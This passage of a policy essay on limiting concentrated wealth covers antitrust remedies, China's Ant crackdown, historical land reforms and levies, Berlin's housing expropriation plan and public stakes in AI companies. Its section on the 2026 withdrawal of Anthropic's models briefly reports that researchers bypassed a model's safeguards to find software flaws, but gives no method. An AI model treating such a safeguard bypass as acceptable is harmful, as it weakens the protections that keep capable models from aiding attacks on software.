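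In the year after Mehta's decision, the stock of Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 45 percent, adding $1.3 trillion to shareholders' wealth, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Enthusiasm about AI explains much of that rise, but the ruling did little to restrain it.

A forced sale of Chrome wouldn't have capped their wealth either, since Alphabet could have reinvested the proceeds. The payments to Apple matter more, because they let Google use its profits to protect the source of those profits. State governments have asked an appeals court to ban the payments, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google and the Justice Department are appealing parts of the search decision,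 and they asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026.

The Meta case concerned growth by acquisition. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed both purchases. When the FTC later sued to undo them, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with services such as TikTok. The FTC appealed, and Meta argues in response that posts by friends make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pursuing the appeal in October.

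Blocking a purchase in advance is therefore easier than reversing it a decade later. But merger law could not have stopped Meta from spending the same $20 billion on new data centers.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with how fast a fortune can grow. The search case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. In five years, a fortune that reinvests everything grows by 28 percent at a 5 percent return and almost quadruples at 30 percent. The trials against Amazon and Apple have not yet begun, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

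### China's crackdown on Ant and Alibaba

The Chinese government restrained a leading company much faster. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ant, a payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market debut in history. On November 3, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

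Regulators had a serious concern about Ant because it arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its books, leaving banks with most of the risk. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from over 50 percent to about 6 percent.

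The case shows that a state can break an owner's control of a leading company in a little over two years. It doesn't show that voters can do the same, because no election or independent court was involved.

Alibaba's market value fell by more than $600 billion between October 2020 and October 2022, over 200 times the fine. Other causes of the decline included pandemic lockdowns, new competitors, tension with the United States, and a wider campaign in which the government all but abolished for-profit school tutoring. Pension funds and small savers bore some of the loss, and most of the lost value did not go to the state or to anyone else. Investors became wary of Chinese technology companies, and the government spent the following years trying to win them back. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

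### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also act within hours. On June 2, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for officials to review the most capable AI models before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

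Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models and computing power for testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

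OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on June 26 at the government's request, without being ordered to, and officials approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every company that makes such models now faces the threat of export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as a system of required approval, so this view isn't limited to the president's opponents.

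These events are good evidence that private ownership of advanced AI does not yet put a company beyond state control. Anthropic's models served hundreds of millions of people, and one letter was enough to have them withdrawn. A government can do this because the company has offices, staff and customers in its jurisdiction and could face criminal penalties for refusing.

But the power belonged to a few officials. Congress had passed the export control laws years earlier and was "frozen" on AI when the officials acted, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The officials were acting to protect national security, not to limit anyone's wealth. The government finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still couldn't tell which models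 the framework covered. The power could also enrich one reinvestor while restraining another. *The Many Open Questions* warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested.

The withdrawal was also too short to affect anyone's long-term share of wealth. An owner who normally earned 30 percent a year would lose about 1.6 percent of the fortune by earning nothing for nineteen days. A ban lasting years would cost far more, but it would be harder to sustain. The longer a government keeps its own companies' products off the market, the more business it gives to foreign owners. By the time the controls ended, a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*.

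### Whether companies capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to one company and costs 100 million customers $10 each. The company will spend heavily to get the rule, while few customers will learn that it exists. The company also has the experts and information that officials need, and can offer those officials jobs later.

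American airline regulation fit capture theory well until 1978. From 1938 until then, the federal board that regulated airlines did not allow any new major airline, and it kept fares higher than on similar routes within California and Texas, where it had no authority. But Congress ended this protection in 1978 even though most of the large airlines wanted to keep it. The 1935 utilities law is also hard to explain as capture, because the industry fought it before and after it passed. The SEC's later support for repeal may reflect capture, or the agency may have concluded that newer rules had made the act unnecessary.

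The evidence on AI companies is also mixed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the technology industry had "bet heavily" on Trump's early hands-off approach to AI and was then shocked by his restrictions. Even if the industry had captured the administration, it was not getting the policy it wanted. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also one of its largest investors, so its role doesn't fit a simple story of rivals using the state against each other.

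Regulatory capture could still develop. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a standard for judging failures of AI safeguards, and Anthropic wants the government to turn such rules into law for every leading developer. This may be the most sensible way to write technical rules, because these companies know the most about the problem. It also lets the largest companies shape requirements that smaller competitors may struggle to afford to meet.

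A cap on accumulation would give owners an even stronger reason to capture the officials in charge of it, because all their future growth would be at stake. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing into law a fixed limit that leaves officials little discretion, such as the 1935 limit of two layers of holding companies. Owners would then have to persuade the legislature to repeal the limit, and they could keep trying long after most voters had forgotten why it existed.

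## Expropriation and land reform

Expropriation takes owners' property, whereas antitrust law and charter limits leave them with their shares. States have sometimes used expropriation to remove a whole class of owners within a few years. Most of these states did so during or just after a war, and few were acting for a voting majority.

### Four ways to take property

The state pays nothing for property it confiscates. It pays the market price in a compensated taking, as governments usually do when they need land for a road, and only part of that price in a forced sale below market value. A capital levy is a one-time tax on everything a person owns, so owners can choose what to sell to pay it.

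Expropriation with compensation can't cap a reinvestor's share of wealth. An owner who receives $100 million for a factory worth $100 million can buy another factory the next day. If the state pays only $40 million, a reinvestor whose wealth grows 2.5 percentage points faster than other people's needs about 37 years to regain the old position relative to them. With a 15-point gap, it takes about six years.

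The official price or tax rate can be misleading, because delays and inflation change what owners really lose.

| Case | Taken from | How much | Compensation | Regime | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1536–40 | Monasteries | Over 800 houses, perhaps a fifth of the land | Pensions for monks and nuns | Monarchy | Royal officials, executions |
| United States, 1862–65 | Slaveholders | Claims to own almost 4 million people | None, except in Washington, D.C. | Elected government at war | Union army |
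| Japan, 1946–50 | Landlords, rich households, conglomerate families | A third of farmland, up to 90% of the largest fortunes, controlling shares | Fixed prices and bonds for land and shares | Foreign occupation | Occupation authorities, village committees |
| China, about 1947–52 | Landlords | Over 40% of farmland | None | Communist revolution | Army, party, village trials |
| West Germany, 1952 | People with property left after the war | Half of net wealth, over about 30 years | None | Democracy | Tax offices |
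| Taiwan, 1953 | Landlords | About a sixth of farmland | Bonds and company shares | One-party rule | Martial law |
| Chile, 1967–73 | Large landowners | Over 40% of farmland by quality | Mostly long-term bonds | Democracy | Officials, farmworkers' unions |

### The English monasteries

Henry VIII broke with the pope in 1534 and needed money. His officials surveyed the church's income in 1535, and the next year Parliament gave him the monasteries that received less than £200 a year. The larger houses surrendered under pressure, and by 1540 no monasteries remained. Together they had received roughly £136,000 a year, more than the king's ordinary revenue. Tens of thousands of people in northern England rebelled in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries, and Henry executed the leaders. In 1539 he also executed the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester.

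Most monks received a pension for life, often around £5 a year. Prices roughly doubled over the next twenty years, so by the late 1550s the same pension bought about half as much.

Henry VIII sold or gave away more than half of the monastic land before he died in 1547, largely to pay for wars. The usual price was about twenty times the yearly rent, and the buyers were mostly nobles, officials and gentry. The seizure stopped the monasteries from accumulating land, which the mortmain laws had failed to do, but it passed the land to other people who wanted to accumulate it. Many of the hospitals and almshouses that monks had run closed.

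The buyers also made the seizure permanent. Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, but many members of Parliament now owned monastic land, and they accepted the pope's authority only after he agreed to let them keep the land.

### Emancipation in the United States

In 1860, American slaveholders claimed to own almost 4 million people, whose market value of about $3 billion was nearly fifty times annual federal spending. President Abraham Lincoln offered in 1862 to help pay for gradual abolition, but even the slave states that had stayed in the Union refused. Congress paid slaveholders in Washington, D.C., up to an average of $300 for each of about 3,000 people it freed there. Elsewhere the Union army enforced emancipation without payment, and in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment voided all claims for compensation.

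Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying the slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing. British slaveholders had allies in Parliament who could insist on payment, while most Southern members of Congress had left when their states seceded.

Emancipation left the planters their land. In January 1865, General William Sherman set aside coastal land for freed families, and about 40,000 people settled on it. President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of it to the former owners. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that in five Alabama counties, large planter families were almost as likely to keep their position through the 1860s as they had been in the 1850s.

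### Japan under occupation

After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American-led occupation took property from landlords, rich households and the families behind the largest conglomerates.

The Japanese parliament passed a mild land reform in December 1945. The occupation authorities rejected it, and parliament passed a much stronger law in October 1946. The government bought all the land of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out above one hectare (four in Hokkaido), and sold it to the tenants. Each village elected a committee of five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land, so people who knew the local fields decided which land the government would buy. Tenants farmed about 46 percent of the land before the reform and about 10 percent afterward.

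Landlords received a fixed price. Wholesale prices rose about thirteenfold between 1946 and 1949, so a payment still owed in 1949 was worth only about 8 percent of what it would have been worth in 1946. Although the transfer was legally a sale, it was close to confiscation for many landlords.

The capital levy began at 25 percent on wealth above 100,000 yen and rose to 90 percent. The government had frozen bank deposits in February 1946, so owners couldn't withdraw their savings and hide them. Even the emperor's household had to pay about 3.3 billion of its 3.7 billion yen.

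The tax office used values from March 1946, so inflation helped some of the people who owed the levy, though not those with frozen deposits. Someone whose house doubled in price before the bill was due could pay a 90 percent levy with 45 percent of the house's new value.

A commission took the controlling shares of Japan's conglomerates, known as zaibatsu and including Mitsui and Mitsubishi, from ten families and their holding companies. It sold the shares widely, often to employees. The families received government bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of the bonds' value. Many of the companies later regrouped under their old names, without the families in control.

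The economists Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez (2008) estimate that the richest 1 percent in Japan received almost 20 percent of income in 1938 but only about 6 percent in 1945. The share then stayed near 8 percent for decades. Since most of the fall came before the occupation's reforms, the reforms probably served mainly to keep the old fortunes from recovering.

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen (1990) reviewed earlier capital levies in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* and found that only Japan's had succeeded. Democracies debated their levies for so long that owners could move assets abroad. Germany passed a levy in 1919 with a top rate of 65 percent but let owners pay over decades, and the hyperinflation of 1923 made the remaining installments worthless. Eichengreen thinks it also helped that a foreign power imposed Japan's levy, because savers had less reason to expect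 a later Japanese government to repeat it. A majority that used repeated levies as a cap would lose this advantage.

### Taiwan's landlords

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. On the mainland it had relied on landlords for support and done little for tenants, but its leaders owned almost no land in Taiwan. The local elite also could not resist, because government troops had killed thousands of people on the island in 1947. The government limited rents to 37.5 percent of the main harvest, and in 1953 it made landlords sell most of their rented-out land beyond about three hectares.

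Landlords received 2.5 times the yearly harvest, or less than seven years of rent at the new limit. The government paid 70 percent of this in bonds, which it repaid over ten years at 4 percent interest. The bonds were denominated in rice or sweet potatoes, so inflation couldn't erode them as it had eroded payments in Japan. But because payment was delayed, bonds with a face value of 1.75 harvests were worth only about 0.9 harvests to a landlord who could have earned 20 percent a year elsewhere.

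Landlords received the other 30 percent as shares in four state companies. Many small landlords soon sold theirs cheaply. The Koo family used its shares to gain control of Taiwan Cement and became one of the island's richest industrial families. The reform thus ended the power of landlords but moved at least one rich family into a faster-growing business.

### West Germany's equalization levy

West Germany shows that an elected parliament can claim half of private wealth. The war had left some people with intact houses and factories, while about 8 million others had arrived from the former German territories and eastern Europe with almost nothing. These expellees made up about a sixth of the population, and their votes mattered to every large party. When the Western Allies reformed the currency in 1948, they told German legislators to share out the losses.

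A law passed in 1952 charged owners 50 percent of their net wealth as of June 21, 1948, with allowances for people who had little. Owners could pay in quarterly installments until 1979.

An owner with 1 million marks in 1948 who paid off the resulting debt of 500,000 marks over thirty years at 4 percent interest would have paid about 29,000 marks a year. Most owners could cover that from income without selling anything. How much of the fortune this really cost depends on what the owner could earn by investing the money before it was due.

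| Owner's yearly return | Real cost of the levy as a share of 1948 wealth |
|---|---|
| 4% | 50% |
| 8% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% |

At first, the owner would pay 2.9 percent of the fortune a year, more than the 2.5 percent needed to keep a reinvestor's share constant at a 5 percent return. But the payment was a fixed sum, while fortunes and prices rose. If the owner earned 8 percent and reinvested the rest after each payment, the last payment would be less than half a percent of the fortune.

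The slow schedule made the levy easier to enact and to pay, and the money helped millions of people start again. A levy meant to act as a cap would need installments that rose with the owner's wealth, which would make it a wealth tax.

### Why autocracies redistributed more land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus found that reforms taking private land for less than its market value were more common under dictatorships than under democracies. He counted these separately from reforms that paid the full price or gave out land the state already owned. His finding contradicts the prediction that democracies redistribute the most land when poor people have most of the votes. His data cover land reforms around the world since 1900, with more detail for Latin America. His dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, also looked at seizures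 of banks and natural resources in Latin America and likewise found that redistribution was greatest under autocratic rule.

Albertus thinks two conditions explain this. Rulers must have a reason to turn on landowners, which usually means they don't depend on landowners for support. Albertus examines several causes of splits between the two groups, including foreign occupation, ethnic differences, a diversifying economy and rulers' wish for more independence. Rulers must also face few veto points, meaning institutions such as courts or a second chamber that can block a law.

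Peru illustrates both conditions. An elected president, Fernando Belaúnde, proposed a land reform in the 1960s, but an opposition majority in Congress weakened it. Army officers overthrew him in 1968. Few of them came from landowning families, and no congress remained to stop them. Over the following decade, the military government took nearly half of Peru's farmland, paying mostly in bonds that inflation later made almost worthless.

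Dictatorship alone was not enough to bring about land reform, since many dictators relied on landowners and protected them. Several democracies have also taken land on a large scale. Estonia's elected assembly took over almost all large estates, which covered about half of the country's land, in 1919. South Korea's elected parliament passed a reform in 1949 and strengthened it the next year. Landlords received one and a half harvests as compensation, but the payments came late and wartime inflation eroded their value. In Chile, two elected presidents carried out most of the land takeover before the military coup of 1973.

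Albertus can explain some of these cases. Most of Estonia's large landowners belonged to a German-speaking nobility, and the country was fighting for its independence. South Korea's parliament was under pressure from communist North Korea, which had already given land to tenants. He also accepts that a democracy can redistribute land when a majority faces unusually few checks. Chile fits less well, because its presidents faced an independent congress and courts.

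Another criticism is that measuring land leaves out most of what democracies do for the poor. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) argues that democracies usually redistribute income every year through taxes and transfers, and leave the ownership of wealth mostly as it was because changes to ownership are easier to block. A comparison based on land therefore makes democracies look less generous than they are. But a cap has to change who owns wealth, and on that point the argument supports Albertus.

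The amount of land a government takes also doesn't show who receives it. The economist Rob Davies and three colleagues model an autocrat who gives some land to tenants to reduce opposition and some to members of the elite to keep their loyalty, so expropriation may replace one group of owners with another. In their model, redistribution is more likely to increase inequality when land ownership is already very unequal.

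### The Berlin referendum

Berlin is a good test of whether voters can expropriate large owners in a stable, peaceful democracy. Owners can't move apartment buildings out of the city, and tenants greatly outnumber landlords. Article 15 of Germany's constitution also lets lawmakers transfer land, natural resources and means of production to public ownership, though no government has ever used it.

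In September 2021, about 59 percent of Berlin voters supported taking over the housing of private companies with more than 3,000 apartments in the city, then about 240,000 apartments in total. The non-binding vote asked the city's government to draft a law. The government appointed a group of experts, most of whom concluded in 2023 that Berlin could lawfully do this and pay less than market value. By then a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had taken office. It passed a framework law setting general conditions for such takeovers. Berliner Mieterverein's *Pünktlich zum Wahlkampfauftakt startete eine Beispiellose Kampagne gegen die Vergesellschaftung von Wohnungen* (2026), published by a tenants' association that supports the takeover, describes this law as being of doubtful value and notes that no apartments were taken over in five years. The campaign for the takeover has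 since written its own bill and plans to put it to a binding referendum.

Voters could influence the plan again in the state election of September 20, 2026. The Left party, which had made the takeover a condition for joining any government, won the most votes. On October 17 it reached a preliminary agreement with the Greens and the Social Democrats, although n-tv's *Rot-Grün-Rot steht vor Koalitionsverhandlungen* (2026) reports that the Social Democrats' leader had rejected the takeover during the campaign.

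The agreement is narrower than what voters approved. It covers about 160,000 apartments, held by owners with at least 10,000 each, according to EFE's *Die Linke, Los Verdes y los socialdemócratas acuerdan expropiar 160.000 viviendas* (2026). *Vergesellschaftung in Berlin* (Kühn, 2026) lists five companies, including Vonovia, Germany's largest landlord. The parties want to limit compensation to €16 billion if the city can afford that much, and introduce a bill in mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Berlin Parties Seek €16 Billion Limit on Housing Compensation* (2026).

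That limit works out at €100,000 per apartment. Novara Media's *Berlin’s Plan to Take Back Homes Will Cost Europe’s Biggest Landlord £7bn* (2026) puts Vonovia's expected loss at €8.4 billion on 120,000 apartments, or €70,000 each. If the loss is the difference between the apartments' value and the compensation, Vonovia would receive about three fifths of their value. The expropriation would then be a forced sale below market value, and Vonovia could reinvest the payment outside Berlin.

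Germany's national government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, wants to stop the plan, which puts the Social Democrats on both sides of the dispute. In July the coalition agreed to pass a federal law against such takeovers by states, and Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Dobrindt plant hohe Hürden für Vergesellschaftungen* (2026) describes a race to introduce it before Berlin forms a state government.

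A complete federal ban is probably unlawful. vorwärts' *Vergesellschaftung in Berlin* explains that, according to the Constitutional Court, a federal law may not serve only to keep the states from acting in areas where both levels of government can legislate. But a federal law could set conditions, and Bavaria has proposed requiring immediate compensation at full value, in money rather than bonds. Berlin could still take the apartments, but the owners would keep all their wealth and the city would have to raise far more than €16 billion.

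The companies are likely to sue, so the dispute will probably reach the Constitutional Court whatever the federal government does, and a ruling could take years. On November 4, Vonovia called the takeover the "wrong way to go" and legally highly questionable, according to Reuters' *Vonovia sharply criticizes Berlin’s possible apartment expropriation plans* (2026).

The companies' strongest argument may be that a takeover adds no new homes. *Mehr gemeinsam, mehr Berlin* (2026), the agreement between Berlin's Linke, Grüne and SPD, calls for 100,000 new apartments, up to half of them from private builders. Those builders may hesitate if they expect the city to take large holdings, although a firm threshold of 10,000 apartments would exempt most of them.

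The Berlin case supports what Albertus found about veto points. Five years after a majority voted for expropriation, the proposal had been through a commission, a framework law and coalition talks, and it still faced a hostile national government and the courts. Some of these obstacles are democratic, since voters across Germany elected the parliament that may block Berlin. But if a bill arrives in mid-2028, almost seven years will have passed since the referendum.

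### Whether dispossessed families recover

Even when an expropriation succeeds, the owners' families may recover within a generation or two. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families who were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. After emancipation, the families who had held more of their wealth this way had lost much more by 1870. Yet their sons had caught up with the other families' sons by 1900, and by 1940 their grandsons had more schooling and better jobs than the other families' grandsons. Family connections seem to have helped, since many sons married into other former slaveholding families.

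The Chinese revolution was far more thorough. It took the landlords' property, killed perhaps a million or more of them, and later kept many of their children out of good schools and jobs. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang and colleagues found that the old elite's children had little advantage over other people, but that the grandchildren earn about 16 percent more and have about 11 percent more schooling than others their age. They attribute this to values and skills that parents passed on, and to ties among relatives that survived the revolution.

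These studies are weaker evidence against expropriation than they first appear. The US census did not record wealth after 1870, so Ager and colleagues had to judge the sons mostly by their occupations, which do not show how much property they owned. A 16 percent higher income is also far smaller than a landlord's former advantage over his tenants. The families regained a place in the upper middle class, but most did not regain a large share of the country's wealth.

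They also recovered mainly through education and work, which would no longer be possible if AI did all the work. The effects of expropriation would therefore last longer in a fully automated economy, and owners would have more reason to resist it.

Institutions recover from expropriation even less easily than families, because they leave no descendants to rebuild what was lost. After the English monasteries were dissolved, Mary I reopened only a handful of religious houses, and Elizabeth I closed them again.

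The greater danger to expropriation has been a change of government soon afterward. Sherman gave land to freed families, but Johnson returned it to its former owners. After the 1973 coup, Chile's military rulers gave back roughly a third of the land that the two elected governments had taken. The English seizure survived because powerful people had bought the land and would have lost it if the seizure had been reversed.

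### Taking data centers instead of land

Most of the successful expropriations happened during or after a war. War had weakened or discredited the owners, and armies or occupation authorities could enforce the decision. A majority trying to expropriate the owners of AI companies in peacetime would have neither advantage.

A split within the elite is more likely. AI companies compete with one another, owners of older businesses may fear losing everything to them, and the US government has already shown it will act against a leading AI company. But the winners of such a conflict may keep what they take, as the English gentry did. If one group of AI owners helped the state seize another's data centers and then bought them cheaply, wealth would become more concentrated.

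A data center can't leave the country any more than land can, but unlike land, it loses value quickly. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, those in a seized data center would be worth about 17 percent as much after five years. The state would have to keep buying new ones, perhaps from companies whose owners it had expropriated. Owners could also copy their AI models to another country before the seizure.

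The state would also need someone to run what it took. Japanese and Taiwanese tenants already farmed the land they received, so production hardly suffered when the landlords lost it. An automated data center might have no such workers, only AI systems that obey the old owner. A government could instead take the company's shares, which would keep the business intact and give the state the owner's right to instruct those systems. But this would be hard to do to a company based abroad. Most leading AI companies are American, so a majority in Germany or Chile could take the machines within its borders but not the companies that control them.

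Delay would hinder the expropriation of AI hardware even more than it has hindered expropriation in Berlin, where the apartments will still be standing in 2028. With seven years' warning, owners of AI hardware could put every replacement chip in another country, and the hardware left to seize would be worth less than a tenth of its original value.

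## Taking ownership stakes in place of taxes

A government could acquire shares in companies and keep them. When a company's chips wear out, it replaces them from its earnings, and its shareholders own the replacements. If a public fund held such shares and reinvested the returns, the public would be a reinvesting owner too.

Suppose private reinvestors own 1 percent of all wealth and a public fund owns another 1 percent. If both earn the same return and reinvest all of it, they eventually own nearly all wealth, half each. A government that waited until reinvestors owned half of all wealth would have to acquire the other half to get the same result.

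The fund grows more slowly than owners who reinvest, by the amount it spends. If it pays out 5 percent of its value each year, its size relative to their holdings halves in about 14 years.

Taking shares also avoids a valuation problem that weakened European wealth taxes. A tax office has to estimate what a private company is worth before it can tax the owner's wealth, but a government can take half of the company's shares without knowing their price.

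### The Meidner plan

In the early 1970s, LO, Sweden's largest union confederation, negotiated similar pay for similar work at every company. This raised low wages, but it also let the most efficient companies pay less than they could afford and make extra profits. LO asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, what to do about these profits. In *Employee Investment Funds*, Meidner (1978) also described the broader problem that companies paid for most of their growth out of profits, so the new assets belonged to the existing owners.

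Meidner and two colleagues presented their solution on August 27, 1975, according to Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025). Each year, companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds that employees owned collectively. The money would stay in the company, because Meidner wanted to protect investment and jobs.

If a company's profit is 10 percent of its equity (the value of all its shares), the new shares are worth 2 percent of equity each year, and the funds own half the company after about 35 years. This takes about 18 years if profit is 20 percent of equity, and about 12 if it is 30 percent. Faster growth would therefore speed up the transfer under this plan, whereas a fixed-rate wealth tax becomes too weak when returns rise. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, reports a projection that Volvo's employees would have working control in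 five years and a majority within twenty.

A tax of 20 percent of returns would be too low to cap the reinvestors' share of wealth if the government spent the money. The plan could have worked at that rate because the funds would keep their shares. Suppose all wealth is in companies covered by the plan, reinvestors start with 1 percent of it, other owners save half their income and the funds reinvest everything. At a 10 percent return, the reinvestors' share would rise to about 1.25 percent over 23 years and then fall, because by then the funds would own nearly half of all wealth.

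LO's congress approved the plan's principles in June 1976 but left the rate open. That September the Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power after 44 years, though nuclear power was also a major issue in the election. Employers campaigned against the funds for years, and in October 1983 an estimated 75,000 people marched in protest in Stockholm.

The Social Democrats, by then back in office, passed a much weaker version that year. For seven years, five funds would use taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares on the market. According to the encyclopedia entry *Employee funds*, no fund could buy enough shares in a listed company to reach 8 percent of the votes, so the five together could not reach a majority. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a verse that called the funds crap. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992),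 in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. A center-right government took office in 1991, abolished the funds and used much of their money to set up research foundations.

The slow timetable made the original plan easy to fight. If a company earns 10 percent on its equity and pays out half of that as dividends, owners who expect to lose 2 percent of their remaining stake every year will value their future dividends about 29 percent less. They suffer that loss as soon as the law looks certain to pass, before the funds own anything, and they have decades to get it repealed. Workers had less reason to defend the plan, because the funds would have paid them nothing individually. A faster transfer would have given owners less time to organize, but it would also have cost them more.

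### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska built public funds with less opposition, because oil revenue already belonged to the state and no private shareholder had to give anything up. Norway's fund is now worth roughly $2 trillion, according to the Hoover Institution, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. The government is supposed to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, its expected return after inflation. But this is a political guideline that a majority in parliament can exceed, as it did during the pandemic.

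Alaska has stronger legal protection for part of its fund, which holds more than $80 billion. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. That rule has protected the principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings, and since 1982 the state has paid part of them to residents as a yearly dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using the earnings for government spending. Although the dividend was popular, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

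Canada makes its public pension fund harder to raid by requiring broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces to change the fund's governing law.

As with US foundations, paying out a fixed percentage of assets slows a fund's growth less as returns rise. At a 5 percent return, a fund that spends 3 percent of its assets a year grows more slowly than owners who save half their return, but at a 30 percent return it grows almost as fast as owners who reinvest everything.

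### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would make companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue issue enough new shares to give a federal fund half of their equity. The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders could not keep control by handing over only shares with few votes. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to issue matching ones to the fund. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI business first.

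Congress could spend 5 percent of the value of the fund's shares each year, but the fund could not sell them. Sanders expects initial payments of about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying that to about 340 million Americans would require a fund of nearly $7 trillion. Because the fund could not sell shares, the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay about $680 billion a year in dividends to all their shareholders. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI investment projected for the United States in 2026, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on data centers, and private reinvestors could put their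 half of the dividends into other businesses.

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

AI companies have proposed smaller transfers. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which suggested a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy. The paper also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps on automated labor, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory".

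In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). The Fulcrum estimates that such stakes in the main companies would be worth around $800 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that value each year would give each American about $120. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) compares such sums with the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024, and suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation.

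President Trump has also said that "pieces could be given to the American public", but by July the White House had published no details.

### Windfall clauses and taxes on AI

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptionally high profits. It might give away 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of the world's output, a threshold of more than $1 trillion a year. Owners have little to lose by agreeing because they will probably never have to pay. But if the clause ever applied, the company would be extremely powerful and would have a strong reason to break its promise.

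OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the equity.

A tax doesn't depend on a company keeping its promise. AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on tokens sold to final consumers. At 10 percent, the company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Because AI companies could misreport the number of tokens, the cloud company running the model would check the count. If the cloud company couldn't do so, it would apply a rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it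 would examine how the model worked internally.

Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so companies could not avoid it by moving their data centers, and countries without AI companies would also get revenue. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people might avoid the tax by running models on their own hardware, and that the countries leading in AI might block it.

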